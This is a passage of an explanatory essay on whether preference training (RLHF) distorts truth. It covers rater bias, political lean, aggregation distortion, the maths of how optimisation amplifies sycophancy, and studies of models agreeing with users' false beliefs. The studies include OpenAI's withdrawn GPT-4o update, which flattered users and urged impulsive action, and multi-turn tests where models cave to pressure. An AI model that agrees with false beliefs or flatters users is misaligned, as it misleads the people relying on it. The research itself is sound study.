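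Mistakes that raters share are harder to find, because agreement between raters cannot reveal them. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that one source could be the raters' state of mind. They hypothesize that people who work for long periods under strain, for example with distressing material, come to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional comfort. If a share f of the labels comes from raters in this state, and it raises their probability of choosing such an answer by δ, the average probability across all labels rises by f × δ.

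With their illustrative figures of 20% for f and 15 percentage points for δ, a pair that would have split 50–50 splits 53–47, which gives the comforting answer a reward lead of 0.12. If the reference model was equally likely to give either answer, training with an optimisation pressure of β = 3 would raise the probability of the comforting one to 59%. Hiring more people under the same conditions would not reduce the shift. A test on held-out labels would not reveal it either, because those labels come from the same workforce.

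Raters who work under shared conditions also provide less information than the same number of independent raters. If they work in groups of n and their judgements within a group have a correlation of ρ, dividing the number of raters by 1 + (n − 1) × ρ gives the equivalent number of independent raters. With a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 raters in groups of 200 are equivalent to about 48 independent raters.

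All of this is a proposal by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, who have no results yet. The evidence that such work causes strain comes mainly from content moderation, not from comparing chatbot answers. They propose looking for drift in raters' choices over a working session or over several months, after allowing for changes in topic, model and instructions. This would require detailed records that only developers hold. Their hypothesis concerns emotional tone, not factual accuracy.

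But the arithmetic applies to any error that raters share. A developer can catch such errors by mixing pairs with known answers in with the ordinary ones. Some of these pairs should involve common misconceptions, because a rater who does well on easy facts may still hold those misconceptions.

Raters' preferences can also depend on how capable they think the model is. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) found that people's preferences changed when the researchers influenced their beliefs about a system's abilities. In the paper's example, a self-driving car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one, and the short road is better only if the car can stay on it. Factual answers may raise a similar issue, since a rater who expects the model to be well informed has less reason to check them.

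An auditor can find labels worth rechecking even without planted pairs. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, examined the same Anthropic dataset of 160,800 pairs. A reward model trained on it still scored the rejected answer higher in 26% of the pairs. Revel and colleagues then used GPT-4 Turbo to judge the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. Where the reward model had agreed with the human label both before and after training on this dataset, GPT-4 Turbo matched the label 86% of the time. Where the reward model had disagreed both times, GPT-4 Turbo matched the label only 34% of the time. Two separately trained models thus disagreed with many of the same labels, which Revel and colleagues attribute partly to ambiguous entries. A developer could send these pairs to a more careful rater but shouldn't simply reverse the labels, since both models could be making the same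 mistake.

### Political lean

On some questions, raters will disagree however much they check. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center polls to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They then compared the models' answers with those of 60 demographic groups in the United States.

The score measures how close two sets of answers are on the scale of options, with 1 for a perfect match. Suppose a question has four options, from "a great deal" to "not at all", and everyone in a group picks the first. A model that always picks the second option scores 0.67, and one that always picks the last scores 0. The table compares an OpenAI base model with a later OpenAI model trained on human feedback.

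| Group | davinci (base model) | text-davinci-003 (human feedback) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | −0.057 |

The later model is further than the base model from every group in the table, including liberals. It is still closer to liberals than to conservatives, as critics of chatbots often complain. It seems to be far from every group because it gives nearly the same answer every time. For instance, it expressed more than 99% approval of Joe Biden, and hardly any group of people is that united. Strong optimisation would have this effect, since it turns a moderate majority among raters into near unanimity in the model's answers.

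These two models differ in more than preference training, so the table cannot prove that preference training caused the change. Santurkar and colleagues also found that the lean varied by topic, and that even the generally liberal models gave conservative answers about religion. The lean also may not match the politics of the raters' home countries. Few of the InstructGPT raters who answered OpenAI's survey were American. Most had degrees, which fits the finding that models trained on human feedback moved towards the views of educated people.

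Approval of a president is a matter of opinion, so a lean on such questions isn't in itself a distortion of truth. Santurkar and colleagues also do not treat a perfect match with public opinion as the goal. The charge of distortion is more serious if the lean affects factual claims. A common reply is that accuracy causes the lean, because a model that favours accurate statements will favour whichever side makes more of them.

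An experiment by Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, bears on both views. They trained reward models to score true statements above false ones, without any human preference data. They used base models of three sizes and four datasets: TruthfulQA, claims drawn from Wikipedia, science questions, and a collection of obvious facts and falsehoods. After removing the little political content they found in the datasets, they had the reward models score 13,855 pairs of political statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning on the same topic.

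In 11 of the 12 combinations, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average, and larger models usually leaned further left. Three publicly available reward models trained on ordinary human preferences also leaned left. Fulay and colleagues checked whether wording could explain the result, for example because both false and right-leaning statements contained more negations. They found signs of this only in the collection of obvious facts.

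The reward models may lean left because left-leaning statements are more accurate on some topics, most likely climate change. Or the base models may have learned to associate factual-sounding text with left-leaning opinions, and training on facts then brought this out. The results by topic suggest that accuracy isn't the full explanation. The reward models favoured the left on labour unions but the right on taxes and the death penalty, and answers to science questions can't determine how high taxes should be. A language model also wrote the political statements and may have worded one side's more persuasively. Fulay and colleagues leave the cause open. Still, it is hard to blame the lean entirely on raters' politics, because the labels in this experiment contained no rater's political opinion.

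### Rewriting the text and regulating the result

Some people propose changing what a model is trained on instead of who judges it. In June 2025 Elon Musk, the head of xAI, announced that the company would use its Grok model to rewrite the whole body of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors, and then train on the result. This could help because base models reproduce errors in their training text. If nobody ever repeated the Great Wall myth, no model would learn it. But Grok itself learned from the uncorrected text, and a model that has learned a misconception will leave it in place and may delete the correction. Whether rewriting brings a model closer to the truth therefore depends on what the rewriter checks each claim against, which Musk's announcement did not explain.

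An executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, directs US federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Truth-seeking means giving truthful answers to factual questions and acknowledging uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The Office of Management and Budget issued guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies.

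Supporters of the order can point to real failures, such as its example of an AI model that changed the race or sex of historical figures when users asked for pictures of them. A government that relies on a model for facts has good reason to refuse a model built to put other aims ahead of accuracy. Critics object that the order itself is not neutral, because it singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as its main example of ideological dogma. They also fear that developers will adjust their models to please whoever is in office, which would repeat the problem with raters by substituting officials' approval for the truth.

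The two principles may also conflict. Fulay and colleagues' reward models were trained only on facts and still leaned left, so a developer could pursue the first principle and fail a test of the second. The order partly allows for this, because it forbids developers to encode partisan judgements intentionally, and nobody intended the lean in that experiment. But an agency that tests a model by comparing its responses to left-leaning and right-leaning statements cannot tell from the scores whether the developer intended a lean.

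### What one score does to divided raters

Disagreement would cause trouble even if every rater were careful and well informed. Standard preference training fits a single reward to everyone's choices, as if they all came from one person. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call this imaginary person a "mythical user" and ask how well a model that pleases the mythical user serves the real ones. They define distortion as

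distortion = highest average utility any allowed model could reach / average utility of the trained model

Utility here is how much a person values an answer, from 0 to 1. A distortion of 1 means that people get all the value they could have had, and a distortion of 2 means that they get half. This meaning of distortion is narrower than the one in the claim that training distorts truth. If people value a pleasing myth more than a correction, a model with a distortion of 1 will give them the myth.

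The loss arises because a vote records which answer someone prefers but not how much it matters to them. Suppose people ask a chatbot about a herbal remedy, and 15% of them take a medicine that reacts badly with it. Answer A warns about the medicine, while answer B omits the warning and is slightly easier to read. For the 15%, A has a utility of 1 and B has a utility of 0. For everyone else, A has a utility of 0 and B has a utility of 0.1. Gölz and colleagues assume that each person votes according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with k × (utility of A − utility of B) in place of the difference in reward.

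The number k measures how reliably people vote for what they value. (Gölz and colleagues write it as β, but it is unrelated to optimisation pressure.) With k = 5, the people who need the warning vote for A 99% of the time, and the others 38% of the time. A gets 47% of the votes and loses, because the many people who slightly prefer B outvote the few who strongly prefer A. Yet A's average utility is 0.15, against 0.085 for B, so choosing B produces a distortion of about 1.8.

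More votes of the same kind don't solve this. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(k / 2) × (1 + exp(−k)) / (1 − exp(−k))

when there are many possible answers. For k = 5 this comes to about 2.5. An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a mix of answers that holds its own in a vote against any rival mix, achieves this limit. RLHF has a worse guarantee, and for large k its worst case is at least about twice as bad.

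The most alarming result is that RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with k when training includes the penalty that keeps the trained model close to the reference model. The proof uses three answers, A, B and C. C is popular, and raters almost always compare A or B with C rather than with each other. Because different groups of raters want different things, no single set of scores fits all the votes. The reward model fits the many comparisons with C and gets the order of A and B wrong. This error would do no harm if the trained model could give C, but the reference model almost never gives C, and the penalty keeps it rare. The trained model's choice between A and B then depends on the incorrect scores.

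In 2026, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues replied in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that this failure is not inherent to RLHF. Nika Haghtalab co-wrote both papers. They analyse a version of RLHF that limits extreme rewards, and trace the exponential loss to a mismatch between the answers raters compared and those the reference model tends to give. If the two match, RLHF does as well as any method can, up to a constant factor. If they don't, the loss in a typical case grows roughly in proportion to k × B, where B is a limit on how far the two sets of probabilities differ on a logarithmic scale.

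The reply doesn't solve the herbal remedy problem, since some loss is unavoidable when votes don't record how strongly people feel. But it largely removes the fear that disagreement alone could make RLHF fail badly. It also gives auditors a reason to check which model wrote the answers that raters compared. For InstructGPT, OpenAI took most of these answers from its own fine-tuned models, the same kind of model it then trained with reinforcement learning. A developer that reuses another team's preference data or a ready-made reward model, as in the Rufus-Air recipe, has less reason to assume that the answers came from a model similar to the one it is training.

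## Examining the reward model: whether it pays for agreement or for correctness

Strong optimisation can make a model almost always give an answer that only a modest majority of raters prefer, as in the Great Wall example. Shapira and colleagues work out when this makes a model more sycophantic. They define sycophancy as agreement with a false belief that the user has stated or implied, which leaves out errors the model would have made anyway.

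### How optimisation multiplies a bias

Suppose a user writes, "I read as a child that you can see the Great Wall from the Moon. What else can you see from there?" Let A be 1 if the model's answer goes along with this myth and 0 if it corrects the user. The average of A is then the share of answers that agree with the user.

In the ideal solution, training multiplies the probability of each answer by w = exp(β × reward) and then rescales. Therefore

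agreement after training = average of (A × w) / average of w

Both averages run over the answers that the reference model would give. Subtracting the reference model's own rate of agreement, which is the average of A, leaves

change in agreement = [average of (A × w) − (average of A) × (average of w)] / average of w

The bracketed term is the covariance of A and w, which is positive when the two tend to be high together. The average of w is always positive, so it does not affect the sign. Agreement with the false belief therefore rises exactly when, among the reference model's answers, agreeing is positively correlated with exp(β × reward). The derivation uses nothing specific to agreement, so the result also holds for other traits, such as length or a confident tone.

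Because A is either 0 or 1, there is a more convenient version. Let p be the reference model's rate of agreement, and let w₁ and w₀ be the average of w among agreeing and correcting answers. Then

change in agreement = p × (1 − p) × (w₁ − w₀) / average of w

Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time and the reference model agrees 30% of the time. Suppose also that all agreeing answers have the same reward and all correcting answers have a reward of zero. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap in reward equals the log-odds of the raters' choice, log(60/40), or 0.405. At β = 1, w₁ = 1.5, w₀ = 1 and the average w is 1.15. Agreement therefore rises by 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 / 1.15, or about 9 percentage points, to 39%. At β = 5, agreement reaches 76%.

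| Agreement before training | After training, β = 1 | After training, β = 3 | After training, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 77% | 88% |
| 30% | 39% | 59% | 76% |
| 10% | 14% | 27% | 46% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 3% | 7% |

The raters are the same in every row. A model that starts out evenly split matches their 60–40 preference at β = 1 and goes well past it at higher β. A model that starts out agreeing only 1% of the time reaches just 7% at β = 5, because p × (1 − p) is about 0.01 for a 1% start, compared with 0.21 for a 30% start. A model that is confident in its answer is therefore largely protected, although its agreement rate still rises sevenfold. This protection depends on how often the model agrees when the user has given an opinion. A model might reject the myth 99% of the time when asked a neutral question, but much less often when the user mentions a childhood book.

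Best-of-N selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of N answers, follows a similar rule. Agreement rises when it is positively correlated with an answer's reward percentile raised to the power N − 1. Only the ranking matters, so the size of the raters' bias has no effect in this simple example. If at least one of the N answers agrees, an agreeing answer is selected, whether raters prefer agreement 51% or 99% of the time. If 30% of answers agree before selection, 76% agree after it with N = 4 and over 99% with N = 16. If only 1% agree before selection, 15% agree after it with N = 16.

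### When average rewards are a good guide

Rewards vary among both agreeing and correcting answers, since some corrections are clumsy and others are charming. When β is small, exp(β × reward) is close to 1 + β × reward, so agreement rises if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. An auditor can check this easily by sampling both kinds of answer, scoring them with the reward model and comparing the averages.

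Under stronger pressure, rare answers with very high rewards can reverse the result. Suppose every agreeing answer has a reward of 1, while 99% of correcting answers have a reward of 0 and the remaining 1% have a reward of 3. Agreement then has a much higher average reward. If 30% of answers agree before training, 49% agree after training at β = 1, but only 9% do at β = 3, because the stronger pressure makes the few high-reward corrections common. Conversely, a reward model may score corrections higher on average and still produce a sycophantic language model, if a few agreeing answers get exceptional scores.

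### From raters' votes to the reward gap

Shapira and colleagues trace the gap in average reward back to raters by looking at pairs in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them. They use only these mixed pairs because pairs of two agreeing or two correcting answers cannot raise one group above the other. For each mixed pair, they take the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer, then average these log-odds over all mixed pairs. If the Bradley–Terry formula fits the votes exactly, this average equals the gap in average reward.

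Agreement can win most comparisons and still have negative average log-odds, because lopsided votes have a large effect on the average. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, and the tenth flatters so blatantly that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of the comparisons, but the average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.405 − 0.1 × 4.595, or about −0.09, so weak optimisation would make the model slightly less sycophantic.

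The formula doesn't always fit, for instance when raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which the average log-odds favour agreement while the fitted rewards favour correction. They also prove that a large enough bias persists despite a moderate misfit. For example, average log-odds of 0.405 guarantee a positive reward gap if all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the reward model's predicted probabilities are off by less than about 3.6 percentage points on average.

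### Measuring the gap in actual reward models

To find out how often rewards favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions, many of them from TruthfulQA, and added pressure from a user. In some prompts the user suggests a wrong answer, for example by asking whether unused muscle can become fat and hesitantly guessing that it can. In others the user challenges the model's answer and asks whether it is sure. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons, then scored the answers.

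On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward. The correcting answers scored higher on most prompts, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the reward contains no information about truth. The share of prompts on which agreement scored higher was slightly larger when the user challenged the model than when the user suggested an answer. It was similar for all three reward models, although the largest had more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest.

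They then had another language model answer the same prompts without special instructions and used best-of-N selection on the results. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward model had scored agreement higher and fell on the others, as predicted. This was expected, because they used the same reward model to measure the gaps and select the answers. Still, the test shows that gaps measured on answers written to instructions carry over to answers written without them. The language model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before.

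Training can still increase sycophancy overall even though the reward model scores correction higher on most prompts, because a minority of prompts with large gaps, on which the model is unsure, can outweigh a majority with small gaps. The 30–40% figure also has problems. Some of the gap may reflect style, since answers written to support a user may be warmer and less hedged, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or tone. Some prompts also contain no misconception, such as one in which the user asks for the model's favourite colour and guesses blue.

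The theory is also idealised, because it assumes a reward model with unlimited data and capacity and an algorithm that reaches the exact optimum. The reward models in the experiment had at most about seven billion parameters, while those at leading companies are often much larger and trained on private data. The same formulas give the smallest penalty on agreement that would prevent the rise, but Shapira and colleagues have not tried it in training.

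### What raters' choices teach a reward model

Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic had already looked for this bias in real preference data. For *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), they had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons using 23 features, such as whether an answer was truthful, assertive or in line with the user's beliefs. They then estimated how much each feature affected the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, but raters also favoured truthful answers.

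No single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Even so, a 56–44 preference for agreement would raise a model's rate of agreement from 30% to 59% at β = 5. When the user is wrong, however, an agreeing answer loses the advantage of being truthful, which works against the preference for agreement. Which effect is larger may depend on how easily raters can spot the error.

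Sharma and colleagues used 266 misconceptions to test whether the reward model behind Claude 2's training favoured agreement over correctness. Anthropic had trained that reward model on human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness. It scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a correction 95% of the time, but the comparison was lopsided because the sycophantic answer was the best of 4,096 attempts and the correction gave no explanation. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, the reward model usually scored it higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time.

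"Hardest" here means the misconceptions that Claude 2 rated most likely to be true. On these, the model's own knowledge offers the least protection against a biased reward.

Human judges behaved similarly. Crowdworkers without internet access tended to prefer the helpful corrections, but did so less reliably for harder misconceptions. The crowdworkers were not the users who held the false beliefs, so they had no need of flattery. Their mistakes suggest that they could not tell good arguments for falsehoods from good arguments for the truth.

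Optimising against Claude 2's reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to praise arguments the user liked and to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. Best-of-N selection with the same reward model, applied to an earlier Claude model, made the poem mistake less common. The covariance result may explain this difference, because the effect of a reward depends on the answers the starting model tends to give. Sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training must have contributed.

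Sharma and colleagues also found that the reward model selected less sycophantic answers, without retraining, when they added a request for truthful answers to the conversation it was scoring. An ideal judge, which always preferred the truth, did better still. They selected the best of 4,096 answers from a model told to be sycophantic. On the hardest misconceptions, the selected answer was sycophantic about 75% of the time with Claude 2's ordinary reward model and about 25% of the time with the ideal judge.

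The more recent *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) helps gauge the bias in raters' choices by separating deserved from undeserved agreement. It examined three sets of human comparisons: HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset that Sharma and colleagues used in part; Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote on answers from competing models; and Community Alignment, which collects choices from people in five countries. The table shows how often the preferred answer was more agreeable than its rival, minus how often it was less agreeable, in percentage points.

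| Type of claim by the user | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is small, and much of it comes from cases in which the user was right. This counts against the simple explanation that people reward flattery. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that unbiased raters could still produce a sycophantic model. If most users' claims are true, raters who care only about accuracy will mostly choose agreeing answers, and a reward model may learn that agreement is good in general. Including enough comparisons in which the user is wrong would address this.

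An auditor who read every training pair and found no flattery could still miss data that makes a model sycophantic. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that sycophancy emerged in OLMo 3, an open model, during direct preference optimisation on neutral data. The paper traces the sycophancy to a "teacher" model. Six other methods that learn from chosen and rejected answers produced at least as much sycophancy. Removing up to 60,000 suspect training examples had only a weak effect.

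Replacing raters with AI judges carries a similar risk. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for values, such as empathy and social harmony, that led an AI judge to favour sycophantic answers. They then trained a small model using scoring rules that either emphasised or suppressed these values. Emphasising them raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points relative to suppressing them. The effect is modest, given that they had picked the values to produce it.

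### People who judge answers to their own questions

Raters may favour agreement with a false belief because they think the agreeing answer is kinder, even if they know the user is wrong, or because they hold the same belief. Shapira and colleagues reason that if shared beliefs matter much, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. Someone who believes the Great Wall myth will probably mark down the correction, whereas an independent rater may know better. The researchers therefore conjecture that training on people's judgements of answers to their own prompts produces more sycophantic models than training on independent judgements.

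Nobody seems to have tested this directly. The large gap for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena fits the conjecture, since its users vote on answers to their own prompts. But the three datasets also differ in their instructions, participants and the models that wrote the answers. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers judged answers as if they had written the requests themselves, yet the gap for invalid moral claims was only 3.4 points. A proper test would have some people judge answers to their own prompts and others judge the same answers independently.

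There is better evidence that people like a model that takes their side. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants. Some imagined being in a conflict where most people would think they were in the wrong, and others discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Participants rated answers that endorsed their behaviour 9% to 15% higher in quality than answers that criticised it, trusted the endorsing model more, and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it. They judged the two kinds of AI equally objective (Stanford, 2026), so they don't seem to have noticed the slant.

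These experiments concern approval of people's actions, for which there is usually no ground truth, so they provide little evidence about factual errors. They also had no neutral version, so some of the difference may come from a dislike of being criticised.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that people considered a chatbot less useful and less enjoyable when it was instructed to be more sycophantic. Their 1,500 participants made choices in tasks such as investing and forecasting, some of them after consulting either an ordinary chatbot or the more sycophantic version. The ordinary chatbot already gave 63% more arguments for the participant's initial leaning than against it. So people may prefer endorsement to criticism but not want more endorsement than current models give. If so, training on their ratings would push a model towards moderate sycophancy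 instead of making it ever more sycophantic.

Despite its slant, the ordinary chatbot brought participants with opposite initial leanings closer together and made them slightly more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people learn to discount the flattery and use the information.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

The best-known case of user approval misleading a developer is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then one of the main models in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. Its report *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

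The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial individually, together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

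The episode is more specific than critics often suggest when they cite it as proof that RLHF makes models sycophantic. The suspect signal came from users, who judged answers to their own prompts without instructions and often without an alternative to compare. Paid raters work from guidelines and usually see at least two answers. OpenAI does not explain how much of its primary signal came from raters, so we can't credit them with restraining sycophancy either. The episode fits the conjecture about people who judge answers to their own prompts, but it can't confirm it because OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations.

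User approval also misled OpenAI when it decided to release the model. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, the standard evaluations looked good, and none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model on the strength of the users' response and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user ratings are favourable. A developer that trains a model on clicks and then tests it by asking whether users like it will tend to approve whatever the training exaggerated.

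### Sycophancy in late-2026 models

Recent models do well on simple tests of sycophancy. In a small trial, *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) found no sycophancy in 22 of 24 combinations of model, method and question type. The questions either contained a false premise or were followed by pushback from the user. It concludes that such tests have become too easy to reveal differences between leading models.

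Sycophancy is harder to avoid in longer conversations. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) had an AI play a user who pressed a point over ten turns, five from each side. A second AI checked whether the model under test gave in without good reason, praised too much or buried its objections. At least one failure occurred in 26% of the conversations with Grok 4.6, 27% with GPT-6 Astra and 64% with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Five of the eight models failed in roughly half or more of their conversations. Nearly all the failures came after the first reply, which is why single-question tests miss them.

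These rates overstate the problem in ordinary use, because Pulipaka and colleagues wrote two versions of each scenario and, when a DeepSeek model failed only one, kept the one it failed. About two-thirds of the failures were also mild enough to fix by changing or removing a single clause. Failures were most common in conversations about family and friends and least common in science and technology, where claims are easier to check.

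An instruction to put accuracy first cut the failure rate to 3% for GPT-6 Astra and 7% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The models must therefore have already been able to give better answers, which suggests that sycophancy comes mostly from how they answer and not from a lack of knowledge. The instruction also made their replies colder. Gemini 3.8 Flash ignored or misrepresented users' feelings in 42% of the conversations designed to test for this, up from 5.5%. A prompt that asked for both accuracy and warmth avoided this and still reduced sycophancy by about half or more in the four models tested, although Pulipaka and colleagues had tuned the prompt to their own scoring rules.

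Newer models are not consistently better. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but slightly more prone to discouraging or moralising replies. *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) scored Gemini models from 1 to 5 on prompts designed to provoke sycophancy. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 1.43 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview scored 1.42, while a generation between them did worse. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no trend towards more sycophancy over time.

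Preference training is unlikely to explain all the remaining sycophancy, since developers can also increase it without retraining. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. The reward model was the same with and without the profile, so a developer who removed all bias from the preference data could still reintroduce some sycophancy by giving the model a memory of the user.

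## Comparing factual accuracy before and after preference training

Sycophancy tests measure what a model does when a user leans towards a wrong answer. But most factual questions don't favour any answer, as when someone asks who built a particular stretch of the Great Wall or wants a short biography of an actor. A simple way to test whether preference training makes a model less accurate on such questions is to ask them before and after training and count the right answers. Some published counts show accuracy rising and others show it falling, often because they count different things.

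### What to hold fixed and what to count

A fair comparison gives the same prompts to the trained model and its reference model. The scorer also needs to count right, wrong and declined answers separately, because a single percentage can hide a change in how often the model answers.

Suppose a developer asks both versions 100 questions about Chinese history, with these invented results.

| Version | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right, out of attempts | Right, out of all questions | Right or declined |
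|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| After | 50 | 15 | 35 | 77% | 50% | 85% |

Accuracy per attempt rises by 17 percentage points while the number of correct answers falls by ten, and a developer could truthfully report either figure. Which version is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If declining to answer does no harm, the later version is better whenever a wrong answer does more than 0.4 times as much harm as a right answer does good. A doctor might therefore prefer the later version, while a quiz contestant, for whom a wrong answer may do little harm, might prefer the earlier one.

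The ten missing answers also don't show that the model has lost knowledge. If the developer made the later version guess at the 35 questions it declined, and it got ten of them right, its score would return to 60. To show a loss of knowledge, researchers have to require the model to answer, ideally using several prompts and several attempts.

Researchers usually score long answers claim by claim. FActScore, a common measure, splits each answer into short factual claims, checks each claim against a source such as Wikipedia, and averages the share of supported claims over all answers. Some versions treat a refusal as fully supported, as in the last column of the table.

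### InstructGPT improved on one test and slipped on another

InstructGPT provides evidence that preference training can improve factual accuracy. On tasks where the prompt supplies the text, such as summarising an article, Ouyang and colleagues found that 21% of InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information, compared with 41% of GPT-3's. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) presented the result as a gain in truthfulness from training with human feedback.

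But GPT-3 is the base model, so this comparison also includes the effect of fine-tuning on example answers. In the results OpenAI published with the announcement, the rate of invented content was 41% for GPT-3, 8% after example fine-tuning and 17% for InstructGPT. The whole improvement therefore came from imitating the contractors' answers, and preference training then roughly doubled the rate. Part of that rise may reflect length, since a cautious one-sentence summary leaves little room for invention, but this can't be checked from the published figures.

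Models did much better on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, after the preference stage. Ouyang and colleagues report how many answers were true and how many were both true and informative, so the remaining categories can be calculated by subtraction. The table covers the largest models, and automated judges scored the answers.

| Introductory text | Version | True and informative | True but uninformative | False |
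|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six sample questions with answers | GPT-3 | 25.1% | 3.3% | 71.6% |
| | After example fine-tuning | 27.1% | 24.4% | 48.5% |
| | InstructGPT | 68.9% | 2.3% | 28.8% |
| The same, plus an instruction not to answer unless certain | GPT-3 | 24.2% | 19.6% | 56.2% |
| | After example fine-tuning | 20.6% | 64.6% | 14.8% |
| | InstructGPT | 31.5% | 29.5% | 39.0% |

With the sample questions alone, fine-tuning on examples made the model more evasive without making it much more informative. Preference training then raised the share of true and informative answers from 27% to 69% and also reduced false answers. This is the strongest before-and-after result in favour of preference training, and it comes from questions chosen because people often get them wrong.

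The lower half of the table uses the same models and questions. The fine-tuned model followed the instruction closely and gave no useful answer two-thirds of the time. InstructGPT answered more often, which raised its share of true and informative answers by 11 percentage points and its share of false answers by 24 points. This result also depends on the pretraining text that OpenAI mixed into InstructGPT's reinforcement learning. A variant trained without that text gave false answers only 6% of the time with the same instruction.

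OpenAI added the pretraining text because reinforcement learning had damaged other skills. In SQuADv2, a model reads a passage and either answers a question about it or replies that the passage doesn't contain the answer. The score, out of 100, measures how much the words in the model's answer overlap with those in the correct one. Without sample questions in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 64, the fine-tuned model 58 and the variant without pretraining text 44. Mixing in the text raised the score to 60.

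In tests on the smallest model, Ouyang and colleagues restored the scores on SQuADv2 and a similar reading test by adding enough pretraining text, but not by raising the penalty for moving away from the reference model to 100 times its default. If raters' tastes had caused the drop, the stronger penalty should have limited it. It seems more likely that the model lost some skill for lack of pretraining text than that it learned to say what raters want to hear. Some of the drop may not reflect lost skill, because an overlap score is lower when a correct answer is part of a polite sentence.

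### Small models that got worse

In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) used the same benchmark, TruthfulQA, to test three Pythia models and Llama-7B, all with about seven billion parameters or fewer. They first fine-tuned the models on the chosen answers from roughly 100,000 of Anthropic's comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, then trained them with either RLHF or direct preference optimisation. Accuracy on the multiple-choice questions fell by 25% on average across the models and both methods.

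Because the multiple-choice format makes the model pick one of four or five options, neither refusals nor longer answers can explain the fall. But even a short course of training on dialogue might make a small model worse at picking options from a list, which could also explain the fall.

Li and colleagues found that most of the decline came during fine-tuning, before the models were trained on any comparisons. Raters' choices still played a part, because the fine-tuning text consisted of answers they had preferred, but the models were trained to copy those answers rather than to produce whatever scored highest. A language model had written the answers, and raters had preferred each one to only a single alternative. If both were poor, copying the better one could still teach a model its mistakes.

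Li and colleagues expect larger models to show the same trend, arguing that size alone doesn't make a model more trustworthy. But they tested only four small, old models trained on one dataset, which is weak evidence for a general rule. The largest version of InstructGPT changed in the opposite direction on TruthfulQA, although it answered in its own words and learned from different data.

### Longer answers contain more of everything

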